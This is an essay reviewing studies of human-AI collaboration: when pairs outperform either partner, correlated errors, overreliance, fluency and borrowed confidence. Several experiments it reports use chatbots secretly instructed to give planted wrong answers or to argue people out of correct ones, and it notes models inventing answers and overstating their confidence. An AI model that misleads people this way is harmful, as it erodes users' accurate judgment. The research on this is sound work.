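A simple example shows what synergy requires. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and an AI 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. Out of 100 questions, they would typically do as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
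|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 |

At least one of them is right on 94 questions, so a pair that always knew whom to believe would score 94%. On 62 questions they give the same answer, and nothing alerts them to the six that both get wrong. The result therefore depends on the 38 questions on which they disagree. If they pick the right side in a share *s* of those disagreements, the pair's accuracy is

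0.56 + 0.38*s*

The pair is more accurate than the AI (0.80) only if *s*, the share of disagreements it settles correctly, is more than 0.24/0.38, or about 63%. It is more accurate than the person alone if *s* is more than about 37%. A pair that settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would score 75%, which is better than the person but worse than the AI (augmentation without synergy).

If the pair always sided with the AI, they would settle 63% of their disagreements correctly and score 80% overall. To do better, the person has to overrule the AI sometimes and be right more than half the time when she does. If she overrules it in ten disagreements and is right in six, the pair scores 82%. If she is right in only four, the pair scores 78%, which is worse than always siding with the AI. Since she is right in only 14 of the 38 disagreements, she needs some way of telling which 14 those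 are likely to be.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of this for decisions between two options, assuming that the person and the AI keep any answer they agree on. If the AI is more accurate, there is synergy exactly when the person is right more often than wrong in overruling it. If the person is more accurate, there is synergy exactly when she is right more often than wrong in switching to the AI's answer.

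They then looked at seven sets of clinical decisions in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and gave a final answer. The AI was simulated in five of the seven. Synergy appeared in three sets, and in all three the doctors alone were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and doctors who used it were less accurate than the AI alone. For example, radiologists reading knee scans were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with an AI that was right 80% of the time.

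Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI erodes the human corrections that synergy depends on. But their counts better fit another explanation, that the doctors overruled the AI too often. In all four cases without synergy, the doctors kept their original answer in most disagreements (68% to 87%), and the answers they kept were wrong more often than right. The knee radiologists, for example, kept their answer 440 times when the AI disagreed and were right 202 times.

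Another radiology study had a similar result. According to Margondai and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the predictions as independent of their own judgment.

### When both make the same mistakes

People and AI systems often fail on the same questions. A blurred scan is hard for both to read, and a common myth about cholesterol also appears often in a model's training text. The correlation between their errors can measure this overlap. It is 0 when the errors are independent and higher when the two tend to fail together.

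In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. The correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. A person can therefore be a more useful partner for an AI than a second AI of similar accuracy. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an earlier statistical model that also implies this under some conditions.

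If the errors in the worked example had a correlation of 0.41, both partners would be wrong on about 14 questions in 100 instead of six. Even if the pair picked the right answer every time they disagreed, they would score about 86%, down from 94%. To beat the AI alone, they would have to pick the right answer in about 72% of disagreements, up from 63%. If the person were right only on questions that the AI also got right, synergy would be impossible no matter how well she judged.

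Correlated errors also make agreement between the person and the AI weaker evidence that their answer is right. If their errors are independent, an answer both give is right 90% of the time, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.41, it is right only about 82% of the time. Someone who treats the AI as an independent second opinion, as the radiologists did, will be too confident whenever it agrees with her.

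People's mistakes can overlap more with the AI's once they see its answers. Shi and colleagues had groups of three people vote on each question. Working without AI, the groups were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. On 12.7% of all questions, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so always picking the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. When people could see the model's three most likely answers with a short reason for each, the groups' accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%. But it rose by 7.3 points on questions that Sonnet got right and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong, which made the groups much less useful as a check on the model.

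A second method, in which the AI split each question into parts and mostly filled in the answers itself, produced a similar pattern. The researchers did not randomise these comparisons, so differences between the groups may explain some of the change.

They also tried letting software choose between the human and AI answers, mostly by comparing how confident each was. For each of 260 combinations of questions, models and confidence measures, they took the rule that turned out best, but these rules still scored 0.3 points lower on average than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. People and models made different enough mistakes that a large gain was possible, but nobody had a good way to tell which answer to trust on a given question.

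### The average over hundreds of experiments

The broadest evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a self-updating meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. AI agents search for new papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers. A paper qualifies if it reports a peer-reviewed experiment that measured people's performance with and without generative AI. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 comparisons, called effect sizes, from 420 papers.

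To combine experiments that measured different things, the analysis converts each result to Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average score with AI − average score in the comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. The full calculation includes a small correction for experiments with few participants, omitted here, and reverses the sign for measures where lower is better, such as errors or time. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, a *g* of 0.53 means a gain of about eight points.

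On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, a clear augmentation effect with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.61 for the effect size, *g*. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But there was no synergy on average, because the pairs did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, with an interval of −0.52 to −0.18). A typical pair would have done better to leave the task to its stronger member.

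Only 171 of the effect sizes can be used to assess synergy, because most researchers never measured how the AI did alone. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the pairs, because it uses the score of either the person or the AI, whichever did better in the experiment. When the two are close, luck helps decide which does better. This slightly inflates the score the pairs have to beat, though probably not by enough to explain their whole deficit.

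The team's 2024 meta-analysis had found a similar result for an earlier generation of AI. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with systems that classified cases and did not write text. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The two analyses share almost no studies, so the lack of synergy was not limited to the older systems.

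The averages hide enormous variation. In the 2026 analysis, more than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments, as opposed to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore looked for moderators, features of an experiment that go with larger or smaller effects:

- **Relative strength.** AI improved people's performance much more when it was stronger than they were. In the 2024 analysis, relative strength also predicted synergy. When people were stronger, pairs beat both members (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was stronger, pairs did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54).
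- **Division of labour.** Pairs in which the person and the AI did different parts of the task showed more augmentation and more synergy. This makes sense, because each can do what it does best and there are fewer disagreements to settle. The patient could say what matters to her, for instance, while the chatbot finds the trials.
- **Explanations.** People gained more when the AI explained its answers. The 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations on either augmentation or synergy.

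These patterns are only suggestive. The researchers tested each feature separately, so an apparent benefit of dividing the labour could come from better-trained participants or easier tasks in the same experiments. They also did not correct for the number of features tested, and with many tests a few features will look important by chance. This matters most for the link between division of labour and synergy, which has a *p*-value of 0.031. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate parts of the task in advance, so there have been few direct tests of dividing the labour.

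The automated method adds some uncertainty. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. An AI agent from another company agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked. Dropping the experiments with the most unusual results still leaves a smaller synergy deficit of −0.20. For augmentation, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

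### Conversation and one-way advice

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They reanalysed data that Chang and colleagues had collected from 667 people, using a pool of 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone and then others with a randomly assigned chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama alone. Working with Llama improved people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points, and working with GPT-4o by an estimated 24.

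To separate the skill of the person from the difficulty of the questions, the researchers used a method from educational testing called item response theory. In its simplest form,

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(ability − difficulty))

Someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and someone one unit above it has a 73% chance. Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. Using two numbers per person predicted the answers clearly better than using one, which suggests that the two abilities are not the same skill.

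The correlation between people's ability alone and their ability with AI was 0.34. Most people had answered only three questions alone, too few to measure their ability well, and among those who had answered six the correlation was 0.64. Even at 0.64, the researchers estimate that at least 38% of the variation in collaborative ability can't be predicted from how well people do alone. Someone who is good at physics is therefore likely, but not certain, to be good at doing physics with a chatbot. Working with AI also narrowed the gap between strong and weak participants, partly because strong participants had less room to improve on a multiple-choice test.

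It is less clear what this collaborative ability consists of. The researchers had a language model rate people's messages for signs of *theory of mind*, the capacity to reason about what others know and intend. Messages earned higher ratings when, for example, people told the chatbot how much they knew or questioned its answer. People with higher ratings did better with AI but not reliably better alone. People also got better replies on questions where their messages rated above their own average. But a clear, detailed message could earn a high rating and get a good reply even if its writer never considered what information the chatbot had. The researchers say they cannot establish the cause. If collaborative ability is a skill, training and feedback might improve it.

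People also did better on questions that the AI could not solve alone. They gained 0.80 units on the ability scale on these questions, compared with 1.40 on questions that it could solve. For someone with a 50% chance of answering correctly alone, these gains would raise the chance to 69% and 80% respectively. The smaller gain doesn't rule out mere copying, because "could not solve" here means that the model was right in no more than half of its solo attempts. It may well have given the right answer in some of the conversations.

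A smaller group wrote down an answer before talking to the chatbot, so the researchers could see how disagreements ended. In 1,395 cases, either the person's first answer or the AI's usual answer was right, but not both. For these cases, the researchers added two rates: how often people kept their own answer when it was right, and how often they ended up with the right answer when only the AI had it. A person who can't tell who is right and keeps 70% of her answers will keep 70% of her correct ones and adopt 30% of the AI's correct ones, for a total of 1. Perfect judgment gives a total of 2. The participants reached 1.47, and in the worked example any pair with that total would beat the AI.

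Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to an older experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021). In that experiment, people saw the AI's answer, its confidence and sometimes an explanation, and then gave their own answer. They couldn't talk to the AI.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Change from person alone where AI was right | Change from person alone where AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
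| Judging whether book reviews were positive | 87.7% | 84% | 91.2% | +6.3 points | −10.9 points |
| Judging whether beer reviews were positive | 81.5% | 84% | 88.9% | +11.3 points | −13.2 points |
| Law-school admission questions | 58.2% | 65% | 69.3% | +24.7 points | −14.2 points |

The AI got 23 questions wrong across the three tasks, and on every one of them people with the AI did worse than people without it. In all three tasks, people with the AI were still more accurate on average than either people or the AI alone, because the AI was usually right and people gained more from its correct answers than they lost from its wrong ones. Higher average accuracy therefore doesn't show that people can catch the AI's mistakes. Experiments with planted wrong answers test the effect of those mistakes more directly. On the law-school task, the advantage over the better of the two may depend on which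 20 questions the researchers used.

Riedl and Weidmann conclude that conversation lets people gain even where the AI is weak. This is plausible, since a person can ask for the reasoning, notice a bad step and try again. But nobody randomly assigned people to either a conversation or one-way advice on the same questions, and the two experiments used different tasks and different kinds of AI. In the older one, people also saw a wrong answer on every question counted as an AI failure. In the chatbot experiment they may sometimes have seen a right one, so the contrast probably overstates how much conversation helps.

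### Why the two papers seem to disagree

Most of the conflict comes from different uses of the word "synergy". Riedl and Weidmann use it for improvement that comes from the joint process, and they measure the gains of 16 and 24 points against the person working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues, who also found this kind of gain, would call it augmentation.

Some disagreement remains after this correction. Llama was less accurate than the people it worked with, so a 16-point gain over the person is also a gain over the better of the two. Pairs with GPT-4o also beat GPT-4o alone, by eight or nine points. Their score was about 80%, which is the person's solo score of 55.5% plus the 24-point gain. Both kinds of pair therefore showed synergy in the stricter sense, unlike the average pair in the meta-analysis.

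The tasks and the way people worked may explain why. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, people made the final decision after receiving input from an algorithm, and about 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks where people chose among fixed options. The newer meta-analysis covers generative AI but combines many kinds of task and measure. In the chatbot experiment, people could question the AI about problems they partly understood, such as a short physics question, and they earned money for each right answer. Individual results vary widely around the average, so one experiment can show clear synergy even when the average is negative.

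A few of the gains may come from conversations that produced answers neither partner would have reached alone, not just from choosing well between two answers. On questions that both partners would probably have got wrong alone, the pairs scored 4.6 points higher than they would have by always deferring to the more accurate partner. People with high collaborative ability even scored higher than they would have by always choosing the better of two separate answers. These estimates are uncertain.

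### As the AI grows stronger

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024, and today's leading models would get most of these questions right on their own. If the AI in the worked example were right 98% of the time instead of 80%, the AI would be wrong and the person right on only 1.4 questions in 100. To beat the AI alone, the pair would have to choose the right answer in about 95% of their disagreements.

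In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini was 19 points more accurate than the human participants. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Choosing between human and AI answers by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference far too small for the study to distinguish from zero. The participants were members of the public, and experts would probably have caught more of the model's errors on the science questions.

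*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) recounts that in "freestyle" chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008, teams of people and chess programs beat both the best players and the best programs. The programs already played better than any human, but their human partners reported finding positions in which their own judgment was better. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, says early teams relied on the program for calculation and on the person for long-term plans. The basis for this division changed as programs improved, and the review describes a moving boundary between tasks where a person still adds something and tasks where the stronger partner does at least as well alone.

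People can respond by taking on harder problems, where the AI fails often enough that they can still improve on its answers. Riedl and Weidmann expect stronger models to make collaborative ability more valuable, because in their data it helped more on questions that the AI tended to get right. But that pattern comes from two older models, and it can't continue on questions that the AI always gets right. Synergy in accuracy seems likely to last on problems near the limit of what AI can do and disappear on easier ones, and that limit is moving quickly.

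A person also contributes more than accuracy. The meta-analyses of synergy cover only tasks that the person and the AI can each do alone, and the statin decision only partly fits that description. A chatbot may estimate the patient's risk of a heart attack better than she can, but whether a small reduction in risk is worth a daily pill and possible muscle pain depends on what she cares about. Vaccaro and colleagues add that augmentation can be the right goal when law, ethics or safety rules out leaving a decision to the AI.

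*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists what people still do better than AI in science, including understanding experiments in ways that are hard to put into words and recognising which questions are both important and solvable. King has spent decades building machines that do science and expects AI to take over much more of it, so most of these advantages may not last. The list also includes moral responsibility, which does not depend on who is more accurate. If the patient's doctor prescribes a statin on an AI's advice and the drug harms her, the doctor is still responsible for the prescription.

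## Why do people accept wrong answers from an AI?

Bansal and colleagues found that people did worse with AI on the questions it got wrong, but the researchers had not chosen which questions those would be. To measure how readily people accept a wrong answer, researchers need to decide in advance when the AI will give one.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, shown beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the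 tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation each time.

People opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. Instructions they couldn't see determined whether it gave a right or wrong answer. Those who opened it gave its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while the group with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave coined the term "cognitive surrender" for this pattern and use it as the basis for a theory in which AI is a third system of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation.

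The 80% figure overstates the harm the chatbot did. People often think of the same wrong answers by themselves, and those working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. On 100 puzzles where people opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they would have solved about 46 alone, if these were typical people and puzzles. With the chatbot, they overrode its answer on 20, so they solved at most 20. The bad advice therefore led to roughly 26 more errors, and people would probably have made most of the 80 accepted errors without it. *Over-reliance* means following an AI when it is wrong and one's own judgment, or no answer, would have been better. By that definition, only about a third of the accepted errors count as over-reliance.

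The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, accuracy fell from 47% with unlimited time to 33% with the limit. Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right but only 12% when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They overrode wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback, but still accepted it more than half the time. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious.

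Across all the experiments, which included 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts, those who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its errors. People who enjoy effortful thinking, or who scored well on a short intelligence test, were better at resisting them overall, though neither trait reliably predicted who followed the chatbot in the second experiment. Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so a high score may partly result from having relied on the chatbot.

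### When accepting errors is a sensible policy

A person who accepts a wrong answer may still be following a good rule. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*. On the rounded averages from the first experiment, having it changes a person's accuracy by

25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) points

The gain is above zero whenever *p* is greater than 15/40, or 37.5%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the gain is 21 points, even though people still accept most of its mistakes.

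The participants had good reason to expect the chatbot to do better than 37.5%, because a chatbot of this kind ordinarily gets many such puzzles right and nobody had told them about the hidden instructions. Accepting one wrong answer from a source that is usually right is not evidence of irrationality, any more than missing a train because of a misprint in the timetable is.

The threshold depends on how well people do without help. In general it is

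(accuracy alone − accuracy when the AI is wrong) / (accuracy when the AI is right − accuracy when the AI is wrong)

| | Alone | AI right | AI wrong | Access pays if the AI is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% of the time |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% of the time |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% of the time |

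(The first row gives 36% because it uses the unrounded averages.) Pay and feedback helped people do better when the chatbot was wrong, but helped them even more when they worked alone, so the chatbot had to be right more often to be worth having. The solo figures in the third experiment come from one puzzle per person, so these thresholds could easily be off by several points.

The calculation also treats all answers as equally important. If losing a right answer to bad advice did ten times as much harm as gaining one did good, the threshold would rise from 37.5% to 150/175, or about 86%. The patient could reasonably accept a chatbot's explanation of LDL cholesterol but require much better odds before believing that a statin is safe with her other medication. This is an example of *calibrated reliance*, which means following the AI more where it is more likely to be right and less where it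 is less likely to be.

### Saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants had to answer every puzzle. Outside the experiment, people can decline to answer, and often should. Psychologists treat that choice as part of *metacognition*, the ability to judge one's own thinking, including whether one knows enough to answer.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this choice with questions that their AI almost always got wrong. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Few people write about such details, so a model trained mostly on text has little information about them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, invented answers. Across five experiments,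 3,132 people each answered six questions, and anyone could write "I don't know" or leave a blank.

| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live chatbot | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b: recorded chatbot answers | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
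| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: advice shown unasked, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: advice shown unasked, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the second experiment, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, people without AI averaged 30 and people with AI averaged 76, though those with AI answered correctly about a third as often.

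When money was at stake, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer. They asked the AI less often (4.5 times instead of 5.3 in the third experiment) and got more answers right. With a reminder beside every question, they also declined somewhat more often. But the gap between people with and without AI stayed about the same. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but found no sign of this in the three experiments that tested it. Confidence among people with AI also barely changed, at 74.

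Based on the averages in the third experiment, a participant with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for one without it. A participant who declined every question would have lost nothing. In the fourth experiment, the advice appeared whether or not participants wanted it, as AI summaries now do above search results, and people declined questions just as rarely.

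Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was not reliable. But the participants didn't know that the questions were a trap, so they may still have been reasonable. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models were often right, and the only question all three got wrong was the one about Monica's vehicle. A person who expects a chatbot to know the colour of a film uniform is therefore not expecting much. Someone who believes she has just read the right answer also has no reason to write "I don't know", so the drop in such answers may simply reflect trust in the chatbot rather than a change in how much people feel they need to know before answering.

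The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse, because it means some people gave up an answer they knew, or could have worked out, for one the AI had made up. Whether this was reasonable depends on why they trusted the AI so much.

### A record of being right

Perhaps people trust chatbots because their answers are so often right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by controlling whether an AI was right. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI that had been instructed to argue for a particular answer. In one version the AI was right in all of the first four conversations, and in another it was wrong in all four. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the participant's own answer.

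In one of the experiments, with 420 students, the AI used the fifth question to try to talk each student out of a correct answer, which students had given with an average confidence of 95%. Among students who had a conversation with the AI and learned the right answer after each question, 67% gave in if the AI had been right on all four earlier questions, and 21% if it had been wrong on all four. Among students who got no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance. The AI's four wrong answers didn't make these students less likely to give in, because nobody had pointed out the errors.

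Trust in the AI also started high. In another experiment, some people talked to GPT-5 and others to a human advisor given the same instructions. When advisor and participant disagreed in the very first conversation, participants sided with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human 50% of the time. Neither advisor had a track record in the experiment yet, but people may have already trusted chatbots after months of using them, which the researchers could not observe. Jones and colleagues conclude that feedback mostly reduces trust in an AI rather than building it.

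The patient will get almost no feedback. If she takes the statin and has no heart attack in the next ten years, she won't know whether the drug prevented one. She would be just as unsure of her choice if she refused it and stayed well. A student who checks a chatbot's algebra against an answer key can much more easily discover that the chatbot is unreliable.

### Fluency read as knowledge

People can also judge an answer by its *fluency*, meaning how smoothly and confidently it reads. Fluency is a useful clue in human conversation because people who don't know a subject tend to hesitate or run out of things to say. But a language model writes just as smoothly about things it hasn't learned as about things it has.

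*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reviews evidence that people interpret statements without hedges as confident. It adds that human raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct. Training on human approval would then reward a confident tone as well as accuracy.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of a model's explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, the short ones had 24 to 34, and the shortest gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations. However, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones at any length, and longer explanations did not help.

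Jones and colleagues compared the effect of conversations with the AI to that of bare messages, which only stated that a particular answer was correct. On the final question, conversations persuaded people 42% of the time, compared with 17% for bare messages. Some of this difference came from the content of the arguments. In the earlier conversations, when students without feedback disagreed with the AI, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Bare messages were no more persuasive when right (25%) than when wrong (32%).

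People felt confident about all of those earlier questions. When the researchers used the questions that people had felt least sure about, the AI was as persuasive for false answers as for true ones. So people can tell a good argument from a merely fluent one when they already have firm ideas about the subject, but they usually turn to a chatbot when they don't have such ideas.

### What the AI knows and what people think it knows

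The probability a model assigns to its answer reflects some of the uncertainty that users miss. Steyvers and colleagues compared this probability, called *model confidence*, with the confidence of people who had read only the question and the model's explanation.

One way to score such judgments is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and check how often the right one received higher confidence. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. Model confidence scored about 0.75 on multiple-choice questions and 0.78 on trivia, while people scored about 0.6. People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions.

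The explanations did not show how confident the model was. People in this experiment recognized doubt when it was stated, and they lowered their estimates when the researchers had a model begin with "I am not sure". Matching such phrases to the model's real confidence narrowed the gap. The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may hedge more appropriately.

Asking the chatbot how sure it is may not help much. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), researchers asked models for their confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. Only one option can be right, so the four figures should add up to 100%. Their total averaged 135% to 243%, depending on the method, when the user had proposed the answer, and 198% to 315% when the answer appeared as the model's own. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that a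 more detailed signal, marking uncertainty on individual words, made people agree with the AI more without making them better at catching its errors.

### The cost of effort

One explanation is that checking an answer takes more effort than copying it. The effect of pay and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment fits this explanation, as does the finding that people who enjoy thinking hard resist wrong answers better. The rise in unaided accuracy from 42% to 64% also fits, since many people could evidently solve the puzzles once they tried.

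Other results fit the effort-saving explanation less well. People opened the chatbot on 50% of the puzzles with a 30-second limit and 54% without, although the limit should have made them use it more if they were trying to save effort. The time it takes to open the chatbot may have put some people off. In the film experiments, leaving the box blank would have taken the least effort, but people consulted the AI on about five questions out of six and then typed an answer. They seem to have wanted to answer, and to have believed that with the AI they could.

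Shaw and Nave always combined pay with feedback, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The other studies suggest that feedback matters more. Marcoccia and colleagues offered pay without feedback, and correct answers among people with AI rose only from 11% to 16% in the third experiment. Jones and colleagues gave feedback without paying for right answers, and a consistently wrong AI could talk 21% of students out of a right answer, compared with 48% without feedback. However, the tasks were very different, and the 10 cents Marcoccia and colleagues offered is a small incentive.

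### Borrowed confidence

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot took on some of its apparent certainty along with its answers. They were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for people working alone, and their confidence did not fall reliably as the chatbot made more errors.

The increase in confidence looks less dramatic when compared with accuracy. People working alone were right on 46% of puzzles and overconfident by nearly 20 points. With the chatbot, which was wrong about half the time, they were right on about 51% and overconfident by about 26 points, so the AI made their existing overconfidence somewhat worse. It increased overconfidence far more in the film experiments, because people became much more confident and much less accurate.

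*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports a similar result from two studies, with 246 and 452 people, that used reasoning problems like those in American law school admission tests. In the first study, AI raised people's scores by about three points, but they overestimated their scores by about four. The weakest performers normally overestimate themselves most. With AI this pattern weakened or vanished, perhaps because weak and strong performers saw equally polished answers.

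People can also become overconfident when they use sources other than AI. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a finding by Fisher and colleagues (2015) that searching the internet leads people to overrate how well they can explain things. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true using retrieved passages, AI explanations or both. Their confidence in their wrong judgments averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was lower with the AI's explanations alone than with the retrieved passages.

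People may also gain this extra confidence in the answer without becoming more confident in their own ability. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) asked 704 people to predict their score on a later test. On average, people in every group underestimated their score, and those who had used AI were no worse at predicting it than those who had not. The patient could be far too sure of what a chatbot told her about muscle pain without thinking she understands pharmacology.

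Confidence measured after an answer can explain why a person stops looking for other sources, but not why they accepted the answer. Someone who is 76% sure of an invented detail has less reason to open a second source than someone who is 30% sure of a guess.

### Ignoring good advice

The opposite error, *under-reliance*, is failing to use an AI's correct answer when one's own is wrong. A study that tests people only on wrong AI answers can't detect this error, and someone who ignored the AI altogether would get a perfect score. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring both how often people agree with an AI that is right and how often they recover from one that is wrong.

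People in Shaw and Nave's study often relied on the chatbot too little. When it was right, they could have solved every puzzle by following it, but they solved 71%. They didn't open the chatbot on about 46% of these puzzles. If they did as well on those as people working alone, not consulting it accounts for about 25 of the missing 29 percentage points, and overriding its right answers accounts for the other four.

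People lost little by not asking the chatbot in this experiment, because a chatbot that is right half the time is barely better than people working alone. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, people with the same habit would score about 22 points lower than if they always followed its advice. That is more than people lost to bad advice in the first experiment.

When people do overrule an AI, they are often wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found that people changed the model's multiple-choice answer 18% of the time. Their replacements were right in 33% of cases, compared with 39% for the answers they rejected. The radiologists reading knee scans also overruled their AI too often. According to research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite, people also underuse advice from other people, typically moving only about a third of the way towards it even when meeting in the middle would be more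 accurate.

In each experiment by Jones and colleagues, the surer people were of their own answer beforehand, the less often the AI persuaded them. This could explain why people follow AI both too much and too little. A person with no idea what colour the turtle was accepts whatever the AI says, while a radiologist with twenty years of practice trusts her own reading. Relying on confidence in this way works well only if people tend to be surer when they are right.

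### Outside the laboratory

The experiments don't measure how often people accept wrong answers in daily life. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the one in the film experiments was almost always wrong. Ordinary chatbots make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may be harder to catch. People can check the bat-and-ball puzzle with a minute of arithmetic, but the patient could not detect an error about drug interactions by thinking harder.

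The participants also had little reason to care whether the answers were right. The film experiments paid a base fee of 30 pence, and many of the people arguing about physics with an AI were psychology students. Someone deciding about a drug she may take for decades has more at stake, and she can also ask a pharmacist. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use other sources, so their experiments measure how well people catch errors from the conversation alone. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone consulted other sources.

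Planting an error also changes how the conversation can go. An ordinary chatbot that has made a mistake may correct it when the user objects, or give a different answer when asked again. Jones and colleagues told their chatbot to keep arguing, and in their last experiment they dropped the six questions on which it had most often given in. The film experiments mostly used recorded answers, which could not respond to objections.

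This largely explains why Riedl and Weidmann found gains even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Their chatbots were meant to help, and the right answer could still turn up during the conversation for the user to recognise. People seem able to do this to some extent, at least on subjects where they have firm ideas of their own, judging by the students who gave in to right arguments much more often than to wrong ones. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the AI's wrong answers were fixed, so users had no chance to recognise a right one during a conversation.

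If this explanation is right, the patient should benefit from questioning a chatbot that gives her different figures on different evenings, because she has a chance to notice the conflict. She would be in more danger from a mistake the chatbot repeats every time about something she has never heard of. None of these studies gave the same people both kinds of error, so the explanation still needs a direct test.

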